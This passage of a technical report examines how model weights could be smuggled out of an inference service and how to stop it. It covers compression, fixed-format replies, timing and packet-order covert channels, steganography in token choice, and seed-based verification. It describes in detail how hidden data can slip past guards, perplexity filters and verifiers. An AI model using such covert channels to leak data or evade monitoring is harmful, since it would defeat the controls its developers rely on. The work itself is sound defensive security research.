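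It is also unclear how much help Opus had. According to the paper's main text, Opus saw the correct answers, but according to an appendix, it used its own solutions in the main results. In another version of the test, Opus certainly had to rely on its own solution, and an AI judge could end the questioning early. Across all problems that at least one Claude model had failed, recovery averaged 22.0 percent with Opus and 21.9 percent with Haiku alone. The early stopping may have caused part of that decline.

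The transcripts help explain the weak results. In 31 percent of the successful cases, Opus had answered "yes" to every question, so checking the steps was enough for Haiku to find its mistake. When the method failed, Haiku had often asked about each step of an approach that was wrong from the start, or about side issues such as how a program should handle unusual inputs. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small and inconsistent gains. Yes-or-no questions are unlikely to help if Haiku lacks a necessary fact.

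Better questions improve recovery, which rose to 51.5 percent on the programming tasks and 13.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam when Opus wrote the questions as well. But the outer site cannot run Opus, so those questions would have to cross the boundary. Ten questions of 20 tokens each would take about 270 bits at 1.37 bits per token, half as much as a compressed 400-token answer.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the inner site could use ten bits much more simply by sending the answer itself, and Haiku could write an explanation to go with it. Restricting the possible answers this way works for exams but not for open-ended requests such as advice or creative writing. Rinberg and colleagues did not test their question method on such requests either.

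The process also adds delay and can make correct answers wrong. If Haiku generates 200 tokens per second and its first attempt and questions total 600 tokens, the revised answer starts at least 3 seconds late. Up to 11 percent of the problems Haiku had originally solved came out wrong after the questioning. This figure excludes the two hardest benchmarks, where Haiku's results were too inconsistent to judge.

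Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest a cascade. The service tries the questions first, sends a short rewrite if the result isn't good enough, and sends the full compressed answer as a last resort. This requires a reliable way to recognise failures, and their AI judge was unreliable. It accepted nearly every algebra answer after five questions, and on AIME it let the process replace correct answers with wrong ones.

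The next table applies the ratios to the example service, assuming that the cap exactly matches the traffic and that an intruder uses the entire cap to send the 125 gigabytes of compressed weights.

| Method, if it worked for every request | Ratio | Data per day | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 | 1 TB | 3 hours |
| Gzip | 0.33 | 330 GB | 9 hours |
| Weak model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 17 hours |
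| Weak model with adapters | 0.09 | 90 GB | 33 hours |
| Short rewrite, then compression | 0.03 | 30 GB | 4 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 | 0.6 GB | 200 days |

Even at ten bits per request, the total is almost twice the 340 megabytes a day at which the theft would take a year. The last row is also far from achievable in practice, because a few failures cancel most of the saving. If one answer in ten has to go out in full at a ratio of 0.09, the total rises to 9.6 gigabytes a day and T falls to 13 days.

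A more capable model at the outer site would fail less often and compress better, but the developer would lose more if someone stole it. Rinberg and colleagues imagine several layers of models, with the strongest allowed to send only yes-or-no answers. They note that the extra layers don't help if every model above a certain size is too dangerous to lose.

### Compressed text and the guard

Compression makes completions harder to inspect, because a well-compressed message and an encrypted slice of the weights both look like random bits. This problem and its consequences are inferences from how arithmetic coding works, not findings by Greenblatt or by Rinberg and colleagues.

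A guard can check little about compressed data, so it has to come after the decoder. The byte meter can stay on the compressed side, since it only counts bytes. But the guard then depends on a machine that runs a whole language model, which is much harder to verify than a device that checks a fixed format. An intruder could try to attack that machine with malformed messages. An intruder who already controls the outer site can also copy the compressed data before the guard checks any text.

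Decoding doesn't necessarily reveal stolen data either. The decoder turns random bits into text that is likely under the weak model, as if the model had sampled an answer using those bits as its random numbers. Encrypted weights look random, so an intruder could put them straight into the compressed stream. The outer site would decode them into a fluent reply to the accomplice's prompt, and the accomplice could recover the bits with another copy of the weak model. The reply would be no better than the weak model's usual output, but a filter for improbable text wouldn't flag it.

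Exact compression therefore helps mainly against an intruder who doesn't care what the answers look like. In the worked example, that intruder needed three hours, while one who wrote natural-looking text needed 30. With a ratio of 0.09 and a matching cap, both need about 33 hours, because the cap is close to the amount of data that natural-looking text could carry. To slow down the more careful intruder, the developer has to leave fewer choices in the answers, either by making them shorter or by using the shared seed to fix the strong model's random picks.

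## Fixed formats, padding and timing

A developer can limit how much information an intruder can send out by deciding in advance which replies the inner site may send. If the guard passes only N different messages, one reply carries at most log₂ N bits, whatever code is running on the server. That limit is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer, about 10 bits for a choice among 1,000 codes, and 8,500 bits for a free-form answer of 500 tokens at 17 bits per token.

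In the worked example, the intruder has to send 125 gigabytes, or 10¹² bits, and the service gives 500 million answers a day. The table shows how long the theft would take if all answers had the same format and the intruder chose every answer.

| Format of the reply | Most bits per reply | Stolen data per day | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 62.5 MB | 5.5 years |
| One of 1,000 codes | 10 | 625 MB | 200 days |
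| Start and end of a passage in a 10,000-word document | 27 | 1.7 GB | 74 days |
| 500 free tokens | 8,500 | 531 GB | 5.6 hours |

The last row applies only if the guard lets gibberish through. Every permitted reply in the other rows looks normal, so those rows don't depend on how well the guard can detect suspicious replies.

An intruder who used every yes-or-no answer to carry stolen data would make about half of the answers wrong, and customers would notice. If the intruder altered only answers that could reasonably go either way, say one in a hundred, the theft would take about 550 years. But accomplices with accounts wouldn't mind wrong answers, so the developer still has to limit how many questions an account can ask.

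### Which services could use short replies

Many businesses already use AI to choose from a list of answers. A bank checks whether a payment looks fraudulent, and a social network checks which of its rules a post breaks. A software company could ask a protected model whether a program written by a weaker model is safe to run.

A short code can also stand for a long text. A help desk could store 1,000 prepared answers at the outer site and have the inner site send only the number of the best one. The customer would read a full page, but only 10 bits would cross the boundary. Similarly, when a lawyer is looking for a clause in a contract, the inner site needs to send only the positions where the clause starts and ends, because the outer site already has the contract.

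The list of prepared answers has to come from outside the inner site, because a compromised server that could write the answers could put stolen data in them. Customers can supply their own lists, such as a shop's product categories, as long as the outer site numbers the entries before it sends the request.

Fixed replies don't work for letters, translations, explanations or new code. An agent could choose its next action, such as "run the tests" or "open file 12", from a menu, but it could not write the code to be tested. The ten-question method avoids this limit only by having a weaker model write the text.

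The developer also has to count failures as possible replies. If the inner site can answer yes, answer no or return an error, N is 3 and each reply carries up to 1.58 bits. Scores need rounding because extra digits increase the number of possible replies. A fraud score with seven decimal places can carry 23 bits, while a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than 7.

### Rebuilding each message

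The limit of log₂ N bits holds only if each permitted reply has exactly one form. Suppose the inner site sends its yes-or-no answer in a message with six labelled fields, and the guard accepts the fields in any order. Six fields have 720 possible orders, so the order alone can carry 9.5 bits, while the answer carries at most one. Extra spaces, capital letters and different ways of writing a number (1, 1.0 or 1.00) can carry more bits.

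Rebuilding each message is safer than searching it for these tricks, because a search would miss any that the guard's designers had not thought of. The guard reads the values it needs, discards the original message and writes a new one from a fixed template. The new message is in canonical form, so two messages that mean the same thing leave the guard as identical bytes.

Most metadata can stay inside the isolated network, since the outer site adds the packaging around streamed tokens. Cankaya and colleagues warn about details that nobody outside can check, such as exact timestamps, processor temperatures and fan speeds. Their device would not remove such details from the content of a message, so the developer would need rules to limit them.

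Some fields have to be random, because an outsider who could predict them could hijack a connection. If one machine chose the random values, an intruder on it could choose values that carry data. Cankaya and colleagues propose that two machines each commit to a number before seeing the other's, then reveal both and combine them bit by bit, so that neither machine can control the result alone. A developer could use this method with random number generators from two suppliers.

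Free text has no complete canonical form, because the guard can standardise spaces and characters but not the choice of words. If the inner site sends token numbers instead of letters, the guard also has to standardise how words are split into tokens, since a model's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same word. It can do this by turning the tokens into text and splitting the text again by a fixed rule.

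### What sizes and release times can carry

A compromised server can leak data by choosing when to send each message, even if the messages are perfectly standardised. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 distinguishable release times for each of a billion messages a day. Each choice carries about 10 bits, so the timing carries about 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, a day. At that rate, an intruder could send out the compressed weights in 100 days without changing the text of any message, and a meter that counts bytes would show nothing unusual.

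Delays on the internet blur the release times, but this only partly limits the leak. If an accomplice can distinguish only 100 release times instead of 1,000, each message still carries 6.6 bits and the daily total is 830 megabytes. An intruder who also controls the outer site can read the times before the delays blur them.

The order of messages can also carry data. If the inner site could choose the order of the 128 users' chunks in each of Greenblatt's batches, it could send about 716 bits per batch. The example service sends about 156 million batches a day, so their order could carry 14 gigabytes a day, enough to send the compressed weights in nine days. The outer site can remove this channel with almost no overhead by fixing the order when it sends the requests.

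Message size matters mainly when the attacker cannot read the text. An accomplice who receives a completion can see its length anyway, but someone tapping the internet outside the developer's buildings sees only encrypted packets. The packets' sizes and timing can reveal a lot even when the server has not been compromised. Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a study, Whisper Leak, that inferred the topics of users' prompts from encrypted, streamed replies. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) reports that an eavesdropper could use timing to distinguish between specific messages to ChatGPT and Claude, or to infer the user's language. These attacks threaten users' privacy rather than the weights, but they show that timing differences remain detectable across the internet. A compromised server could therefore create such differences on purpose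 to send out weight data, and a thief tapping the connection would not need an account.

### How much leakage to accept

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* is part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. It rates the bandwidth of such a covert channel as "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. Under the guideline, channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect serious leaks.

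The guideline sets limits above zero because slowing a covert channel often slows the system for legitimate users too. Recording the channel's use doesn't slow the system for them. DST Group, an Australian defence research agency, cites a similar argument that nobody can fully eliminate covert channels without significant operational drawbacks.

These limits are much stricter than model weights require. At 100 bits per second, the rate the Orange Book calls high, sending the compressed weights would take more than 300 years. The one-year cap of 340 megabytes a day equals about 31,000 bits per second, more than 300 times that rate. The Orange Book also had to protect short secrets, such as a 256-bit encryption key, which would leak in a little over four minutes at even 1 bit per second.

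But a developer has to add up the leaks from all conversations. If a million users are connected at once and each conversation leaks 0.1 bits per second, every conversation is within the Orange Book's limits, yet together they leak more than a gigabyte a day.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, also argues for tolerating small leaks. It considers how inspectors could monitor a data center under an international agreement, and would accept leaks of a few kilobits per second because defences then become much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years. Compressing the file eightfold first would cut that to about five months, so the tolerable rate depends on the model's size and the compression factor k.

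### The Pump

The inner site's confirmations of incoming prompts are another timing channel. A compromised server can confirm one prompt quickly and the next slowly, and an accomplice at the outer site can read the delays as zeros and ones. A data diode would close this channel, but then the outer site could not tell whether the inner site had crashed.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a compromise in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*. The Pump is a trusted device between the two sites. It buffers and confirms each incoming message, and the inner site collects the message later, so the inner site's timing normally has no direct effect on the confirmation.

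But the buffer can fill up. The Pump then has to wait for the inner site to collect a message before it can accept another, so the outer site can again observe the server's timing. An intruder could fill the buffer on purpose by collecting messages slowly.

To prevent this, the Pump delays its confirmations by random amounts whose average tracks the inner site's recent response times. The outer site then sends messages about as fast as the inner site collects them, so the buffer rarely fills. If the intruder slows the inner site down, the average rises and later signals take longer. The random delays have no fixed maximum, because any delay above a known maximum would be an unmistakable signal.

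If a confirmation takes at least t seconds and the buffer holds n messages, the channel could carry up to 1/t bits per second without the added delays. Kang and Moskowitz calculate that their scheme reduces this to at most 1/(n × t). With t at 1 millisecond and n at 100, the limit falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10. They based this on an analysis of three attacks on the Pump, but relied partly on judgment for one of them because a full analysis was too complicated. They had not yet simulated the device.

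In normal use, the Pump should barely slow the link, since sending prompts faster than the inner site can take them would gain little. When an intruder tries to signal, the whole link slows down. The Pump also needs memory for its buffer, and someone has to make sure that the Pump itself is trustworthy.

The Pump would suit the inbound link of a two-site service, but it does not protect the completions. Kang and Moskowitz considered only messages sent to the more secret system and the acknowledgements of those messages.

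### Equal messages at fixed intervals

The strictest remedy for the outbound link is for the device to send messages of the same size at fixed intervals, using dummy data when no real message is ready. Someone who cannot decrypt the traffic then sees the same pattern all day.

Lee, Drean and colleagues built and measured such a system in *IOValve* (2025). Each server's only network connection runs through a card that is effectively a separate computer. The card collects data from the server, encrypts it and sends it in equal-sized blocks on a fixed schedule.

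The card needs its own memory because activity in the server's memory can affect network delay. In an ordinary setup, the network hardware reads data directly from the server's memory. When Lee and colleagues kept that memory very busy, the average network delay rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds. Malicious code could use this difference to send a signal, even without control of the network. When the data was in the card's memory instead, the delay was 7.04 microseconds without the extra load and 7.09 with it.

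The schedule cut network throughput by 17 to 39 percent and increased the delay of each transfer by at least 77 percent. Actual workloads slowed less, because the processors spend most of their time computing. When two servers ran an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on batches of prompts, token generation was 0.2 to 8.5 percent slower, and 1.4 percent slower at the most efficient batch size.

Lee and colleagues measured the fairly regular traffic between servers jointly running a model. They consider their system less suitable for chatbots because nobody knows in advance how long a prompt or an answer will be, and the fixed block size has to be large enough for both.

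If the example service's longest answer is 4,000 tokens and its average is 400, padding every answer to the maximum multiplies the traffic by ten. Releasing every complete answer after the same delay would make all users wait the 80 seconds that the longest answer takes. The developer could instead allow four sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens), each with a matching release time. A 400-token answer would then need only 25 percent padding and arrive after about 10 seconds instead of 8, while the choice of size would leak at most 2 bits per answer.

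Fixed timing is easier for a yes-or-no service. If almost every answer is ready within half a second, the guard can release each one exactly one second after its prompt arrives and send an error in place of any that isn't ready by then.

A constant-rate link also must always run at its peak speed. If the peak is three times the average load, two thirds of the blocks on the example service's link would be dummies. The guard should create these dummies, because a compromised server could fill them with stolen data. An intruder who controls the outer site can tell dummies from real blocks, so padding alone does not stop the server from signalling by choosing which blocks to leave empty.

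### What changes when replies are streamed

Streaming a 400-token answer in chunks of ten tokens lets the intruder choose 40 release times instead of one. With 1,000 distinguishable times for each chunk, the timing of one answer could carry about 400 bits, compared with about 17 bits from hiding one bit in each sentence. At 500 million answers a day, timing could carry 25 gigabytes a day, enough to send the compressed weights in five days.

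A fixed schedule sharply reduces how much information the server can leak through timing, but doesn't eliminate the leak. Suppose the guard releases a chunk every 0.2 seconds but allows pauses. The server can then choose at each step whether to provide a chunk. If it can stretch an answer over 80 steps, the pattern of pauses can carry up to 80 bits per answer, or 5 gigabytes a day across the service.

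To remove the pauses, the guard can release text more slowly than the model generates it. If the model generates 50 tokens per second and the guard releases 40, the guard builds up a reserve that covers short interruptions, and a 400-token answer takes 10 seconds instead of 8. If the reserve runs out, the guard ends the answer with an error. The user loses the rest of the answer, but the server cannot signal by pausing and resuming.

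Cankaya and colleagues would also fix the number of packets each connection sends in every time window and the order in which connections send them. If the count weren't fixed, it could carry up to 19 bits per 10-millisecond window. On one 100 Gbit/s link, that is about 20 megabytes a day, too little to leak a 2-terabyte model quickly. They consider packet order a much larger channel. Even with both fixed, the server can still signal by varying when connections open and close.

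It can also leak data by faking a hardware failure partway through an answer. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where it stops can encode up to 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 processors has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, so an intruder who stayed within the normal rate could leak only about a kilobit a day. Staff would therefore have to watch for an unusual number of failures.

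The intruder might also avoid the schedule by signalling through the hardware. A malicious transmitter could vary the polarisation of the light in an optical fibre, or add a colour that the guard doesn't check. MIRI proposes converting the light to an electrical signal at the boundary and sending it on with a new, trusted light source. Its survey also covers signals that bypass the cable. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through 15 centimetres of concrete. At that rate, sending the compressed weights would take about four months. MIRI estimates that shielding, filters and jammers would cost 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the equipment they protect, though it has not built a prototype.

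### Gateways with very little bandwidth

A developer could combine these ideas by connecting the inner site through a link so slow that no hidden channel in its messages could carry much. In January 2026, a contributor to the SL5 project, posting as luiscosio on the forum Hacker News, wrote that "we're prototyping ideas like air-gapped or very low-bandwidth inference gateways". Users would reach the model through narrow channels such as a serial cable, an optical link or sound, with monitoring and an explicit account of the expected attacks.

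The post was a reply to someone who thought that locking up the weights was pointless as long as attackers could query the model. luiscosio answered that some of the work was moving away from assuming that access would always be unrestricted. The gateways were meant to help people think about serving much more capable models, not to be practical for today's. The post gives no design, data rate or test result, but it points to a project on "constrained and minimal inference pathways" at SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

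The SL5 Task Force could bring such prototypes to the people who would have to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators and chip providers among the task force's more than 50 participants.

A serial line running at 19,200 bits per second, for example, could carry plain text at 40 bits per token for fewer than ten simultaneous conversations, each at 50 tokens per second. With the compression to 1.37 bits per token that Rinberg and colleagues achieved, it could carry about 280.

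The same line could handle all 500 million daily requests if each answer were a single yes or no. It would have to carry about 17,400 answers per second in the busiest hour, and they would not need IDs if they returned in the same order as the requests. An intruder who filled the line day and night would need about 20 months to send the compressed weights.

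## Recomputing outputs to find hidden data

Most customers want free text, and fixed formats cannot limit the data an intruder hides in the choice of words. To find that data, the developer has to tell altered answers from unaltered ones, either by inspecting the text or by running the model again and comparing the results.

### Filters that read only the text

The simplest filters look for patterns such as long strings of digits. An intruder can evade these filters by writing the same data as words, as Rinberg and colleagues point out in the paper the one-day estimate comes from.

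A perplexity filter is harder to avoid. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and it measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, while randomly chosen tokens would score in the hundreds of thousands. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed running a small model over all outgoing data and blocking or flagging text that scores as unnatural. The check can run after the answer has left, so users don't wait for it. The developer can also tolerate many false alarms, because even if 100 megabytes of flagged text still got out every day, an uncompressed 2-terabyte model would take 20,000 days to leave.

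A commenter on the post objected that fluent text can still carry hidden data, and argued that compression was strictly better. A small model can compress low-perplexity text, so the developer might as well compress it and enforce a hard limit on the compressed size. Karvonen replied that the filter still reduces how much data each word can carry, and that it can run before the compression step.

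Even better filters of this kind can't guarantee that they will catch hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues restate a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, which says that if basic cryptography works, then for any practical filter there is a way to hide messages so that the filter flags them hardly more often than honest text. This method may need a great deal of computation. The hidden message can contain almost as many bits as the honest text has entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. To limit how much can be hidden, the developer therefore has to make honest answers more predictable to whoever checks them.

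### What the seed adds

In the system that Rinberg and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, a logging server records every prompt and completion, along with each request's seed and the exact versions of the model and its code. A separate verification server picks a secret random sample from the log, recomputes the completions with a trusted copy of the model, and flags tokens that are unlikely under the recorded seed. Security staff then investigate large discrepancies.

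Many servers pick tokens using the Gumbel-max trick. The server uses the seed to calculate one random number for each possible token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a distribution that makes the chance of picking each token equal to its probability. The calculation might look like this for the text that began "the quick brown":

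| Next token | Probability | Logarithm | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| dog | 0.10 | −2.30 | 2.90 | 0.60 |
| cat | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.50 | −2.50 |

With this seed, an honest server has to send "dog". If an intruder sends "fox" instead, a perplexity filter would not flag it, because "fox" is the more natural word. The verifier calculates the same totals and finds that the total for "fox" is 0.86 lower than the total for "dog". The earlier method of generating several sentences and sending a suitable one also fails this check, because the chosen sentence does not follow from the logged seed.

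In the companion paper *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) measured how much the seed contributes. They served a model whose weights they had crudely rounded to 4 bits, and adjusted its temperature (which sets how random its choices are) until its average cross-entropy matched the original model's. A detector based on cross-entropy alone then did little better than chance, but the check that used the seed still detected the altered model.

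### Why checking costs less than generating

The verifier reads the prompt and the logged answer in one pass and computes the model's probabilities at every position, each based on the words actually sent up to that point. If it generated the answer again instead, a single different token would end the comparison, because a text that continues from "the cat sat on" soon has nothing in common with one that continues from "the cat sat beside".

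Reading is also faster than generating. A processor can read many tokens in parallel, but it has to load data from memory again for each token it generates. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that throughput is 3 to 10 times higher for reading.

The saving depends on the length of the prompt, because the verifier has to read it too. If generating a token takes five times as much computation as reading one, a request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 400-token answer takes 3,000 units of computation to serve and 1,400 to check. Checking every answer would increase total computation by almost half, and checking one in a hundred would increase it by about 0.5 percent.

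Verification takes more work when a model uses reasoning that users don't see. If the model reasons for 5,000 tokens before a 500-token answer, the log has to include the reasoning and the verifier has to check it. Otherwise an intruder could alter the reasoning to steer the model towards an answer that carries hidden data.

### Why honest answers still differ

Even with the same seed, two honest runs sometimes produce different text, because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the final sum then rounds to 1.01.

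A server processes many users' requests together as a batch, and the batch's size affects how the server splits up its sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. With one request, the processor may calculate (a + b) + (c + d) so that two of its units can work at once. With four requests, both units have enough to do, and each adds a + b + c + d in order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests are in the batch. The difference is usually tiny, but if two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model outputs.

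Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. About 95 percent of the positions in the texts had only one continuation, about 5 percent had two and 0.2 percent had more. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, 99.8 percent of positions had only one, so most of the variation seems to come from conditions in a busy data center. Karvonen and colleagues found that the server and verifier agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens, and that where they disagreed, there were typically only two or three candidate tokens.

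To avoid detection, a thief has to hide data in these few places. The verifier therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to pick each token, given the seed and normal rounding noise, and flags any token whose likelihood is below a threshold.

### A limit on undetected theft

Rinberg and colleagues model the theft as a game to calculate how much data can get through. A string X of n random bits represents the weights. The sender controls the inference server, sees X and the seed, and writes an answer of ℓ tokens. A warden, representing the verifier, can flag the answer, in which case the sender and receiver lose. If the answer passes, the receiver must recover all of X from it to win. The warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no sender and receiver pair can win with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of guessing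 X.

Suppose that an answer has probability P under its seed and that the warden accepts it only if −log₂(P)/ℓ is at most τ. Every accepted answer then has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the warden can accept at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers. The main theorem follows from this count:

ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ

The thieves cannot reliably send more than ℓτ bits in ℓ tokens. With τ at 0.1, for example, a 400-token answer can reliably carry at most 40 bits. The limit holds even if the receiver knows the seed and all the model's probabilities.

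The theorem's guarantee about false alarms is much weaker. Its formula for α gives a value above 1 unless τ exceeds about 17 bits, the most a token can carry, and a warden that lenient would stop nothing. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured.

Another theorem gives a tighter limit if the receiver does not know the seed and the sender has little time to search for convenient answers. If a share p of positions allows q different tokens, the thieves can send only slightly more than p × log₂ q bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues take p = 2 percent and q = 2 from their experiments, which gives a limit of about 0.02 bits per token. They warn that a thief might find prompts with more such positions. Their formula for a third limit, which should be the tightest, gives 0.86 bits per token at the same values, so it probably contains a mistake.

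### What the experiments found

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat dataset also used in the compression experiments, and answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted how many tokens the verifier would accept at each position, without building an attack, and assumed that a thief could use all of them. This assumption probably overstates what a real thief could do.

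On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the models, the likelihood test gave about 0.1 percent of correct tokens the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's eight most likely. A token that fails only the likelihood test counts as suspicious, and their calculation assumes the thief can use it to carry 3 bits (log₂ 8). A token that fails both tests counts as dangerous.

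On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the information that the answers could otherwise carry, slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻² in the abstract and 10⁻² percent in the list of contributions. The second figure must be correct, because the result charts are in percent. At that rate, the verifier wrongly flags one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous. The test set had at most 250,000 tokens per model, so the estimate is based on at most about 25 false alarms per model.

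The paper also gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means 1,000 gigabits, or 125 gigabytes. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take eight days to send out. The paper's figure of about one day requires 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, and one of its chart captions assumes 1 terabyte a day.

In the worked example, a token from Qwen3's vocabulary can carry 17.2 bits, and 0.5 percent of that is 0.086 bits. The service sends 200 billion tokens a day, so a thief who stays within the limit gets 2.15 gigabytes a day and needs 58 days to steal the compressed weights. The earlier estimate of 25 days applied the 0.5 percent to the full terabyte of text, in which each token takes up about 40 bits, more than twice what it can carry.

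The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who sends gibberish. In the example, a thief who writes natural-looking text needs 30 hours, so verification slows that thief by a factor of about 46.

Both figures also depend on the developer monitoring suspicious tokens. A thief who made every token suspicious, but none dangerous, could send up to 3 bits per token, about 35 times the limit. In the main result, fewer than 0.5 percent of honest tokens were suspicious, so a user or server with a much higher share would stand out. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing users or processors in proportion to the suspicious tokens they produce.

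### From flagged tokens to an alarm

One false alarm in 10,000 tokens is still a lot for a large service. About 4 percent of honest 400-token answers would contain at least one dangerous token. Checking all of the example service's traffic would produce 20 million false alarms a day. Staff couldn't review that many, and blocking every flagged answer would annoy millions of customers.

The developer has to combine the scores of many tokens instead, and Rinberg and colleagues see no single right way to combine them. A thief might use one account heavily, change one token in each of many users' answers, or use only answers from a single processor. Adding up the scores by account would reveal the first pattern but miss the other two. The developer can protect users' privacy to some extent by counting under pseudonyms that change regularly and opening conversations only when a count gets too high.

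The sample can be small. If one answer in a hundred carries stolen data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. But 460 answers would also include about 18 honest ones with a dangerous token. The developer can easily tell these from an answer that ignores the seed altogether, since many of that answer's tokens will fail. An answer with one altered token is hard to tell from an honest one with a dangerous token, so the developer needs many such answers to see a pattern.

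Checking a sample of answers after they have left also does nothing to stop a thief who is willing to be caught. In the worked example, that thief needs three hours, so the verifier would have to find the altered answers and someone would have to shut off the service well before then. The developer could instead hold every answer until it passes, an option Rinberg and colleagues mention. This would require checking all traffic, and users would lose streaming unless the verifier checked each answer in chunks.

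### What has to remain trustworthy

The proofs assume that the thief has no side channels, so the developer has to control timing separately. They also assume that several other parts of the system have not been compromised.

The verifier needs a full copy of the weights, which gives thieves a second place to steal them from. It is easier to protect than an inference server because it doesn't have to be fast and needs to send out very little. If it checks 1 percent of the example's answers and reports one bit for each, it sends 625 kilobytes a day, and stealing the compressed weights that way would take about 550 years. Rinberg and colleagues suggest simple code that staff can review closely, processors with built-in protection, or even ordinary CPUs. Several verifiers run by separate teams would be safer still. A tampered software update that reached both the inference server and the verifier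 would defeat the scheme, which is a reason to give the verifier an older version of the code from before any suspected break-in.

The log has to record the outputs that were actually sent. If the inference server kept the log, it could record the model's real output and send a different one. In the two-site design, the guard is well placed to keep the log because every message passes through it. Rinberg and colleagues would also store a hash of each entry in several independent systems, so that a thief could not later change the log undetected.

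Thieves must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will check, or they would hide data only in the others. The developer can choose the sample after the log entry is final, using random numbers that the inference server cannot access.

The paper's threat model lets users choose seeds, but an appendix assumes that the adversary can't influence them. The risk depends on who chooses the seed. An accomplice outside doesn't know the weights, so they can't encode them in a seed. The inference server has the weights, and if it could choose seeds, or restart a request until it got a convenient one, its answers would carry data and still pass the check. The outer site can prevent this by issuing the seed itself, as long as the server can't get a new one by reporting a failure.

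Finally, the verifier has to pick tokens exactly as the server does. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, often making generation 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which gives a thief more tokens to choose from. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested their methods on speculative decoding.

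### Getting rid of the rounding differences

If an honest server always produced the same answer for a given prompt and seed, the verifier could recompute an answer and check that the two were identical. One changed token in a checked answer would prove that something was wrong, and there would be no rounding noise for a thief to hide data in.

To make outputs exactly reproducible, the server has to add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This used to slow servers substantially. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small Qwen model in September 2025, with an overhead of about 61.5 percent. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, then reduced the overhead to about 34 percent. Other tests found larger slowdowns. In one experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that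 needed exact reproducibility slowed the whole batch and cut throughput by 56 percent. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent.

They avoided much of this loss by keeping the standard fast code and always running batches of the same size, filling empty places with dummy entries. Throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than with the fixed-order code. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size. The approach works best for a busy server, because at quiet times most of the computation is spent on dummy entries.

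The most useful result for a public service is from November 2026. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in a fixed order, and that results vary because the server picks different routines for different batches. They fixed only the few values that determine this choice. On models with 30 and 70 billion weights, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times as long for the built-in reproducible modes of two common serving programs.

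They also generated 512 answers with fixed seeds on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then generated them again in different batches. All 512 were identical, bit for bit. Recalculating the probabilities of the finished answers also gave identical values, which matters because a verifier reads answers instead of generating them. Throughput in this test was 13 percent below normal.

At least one leading developer, the Chinese lab DeepSeek, already uses fixed-order calculations for training and serving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one of its models, describes their overhead during generation as negligible. DeepSeek wanted them for debugging and consistent training, not for security.

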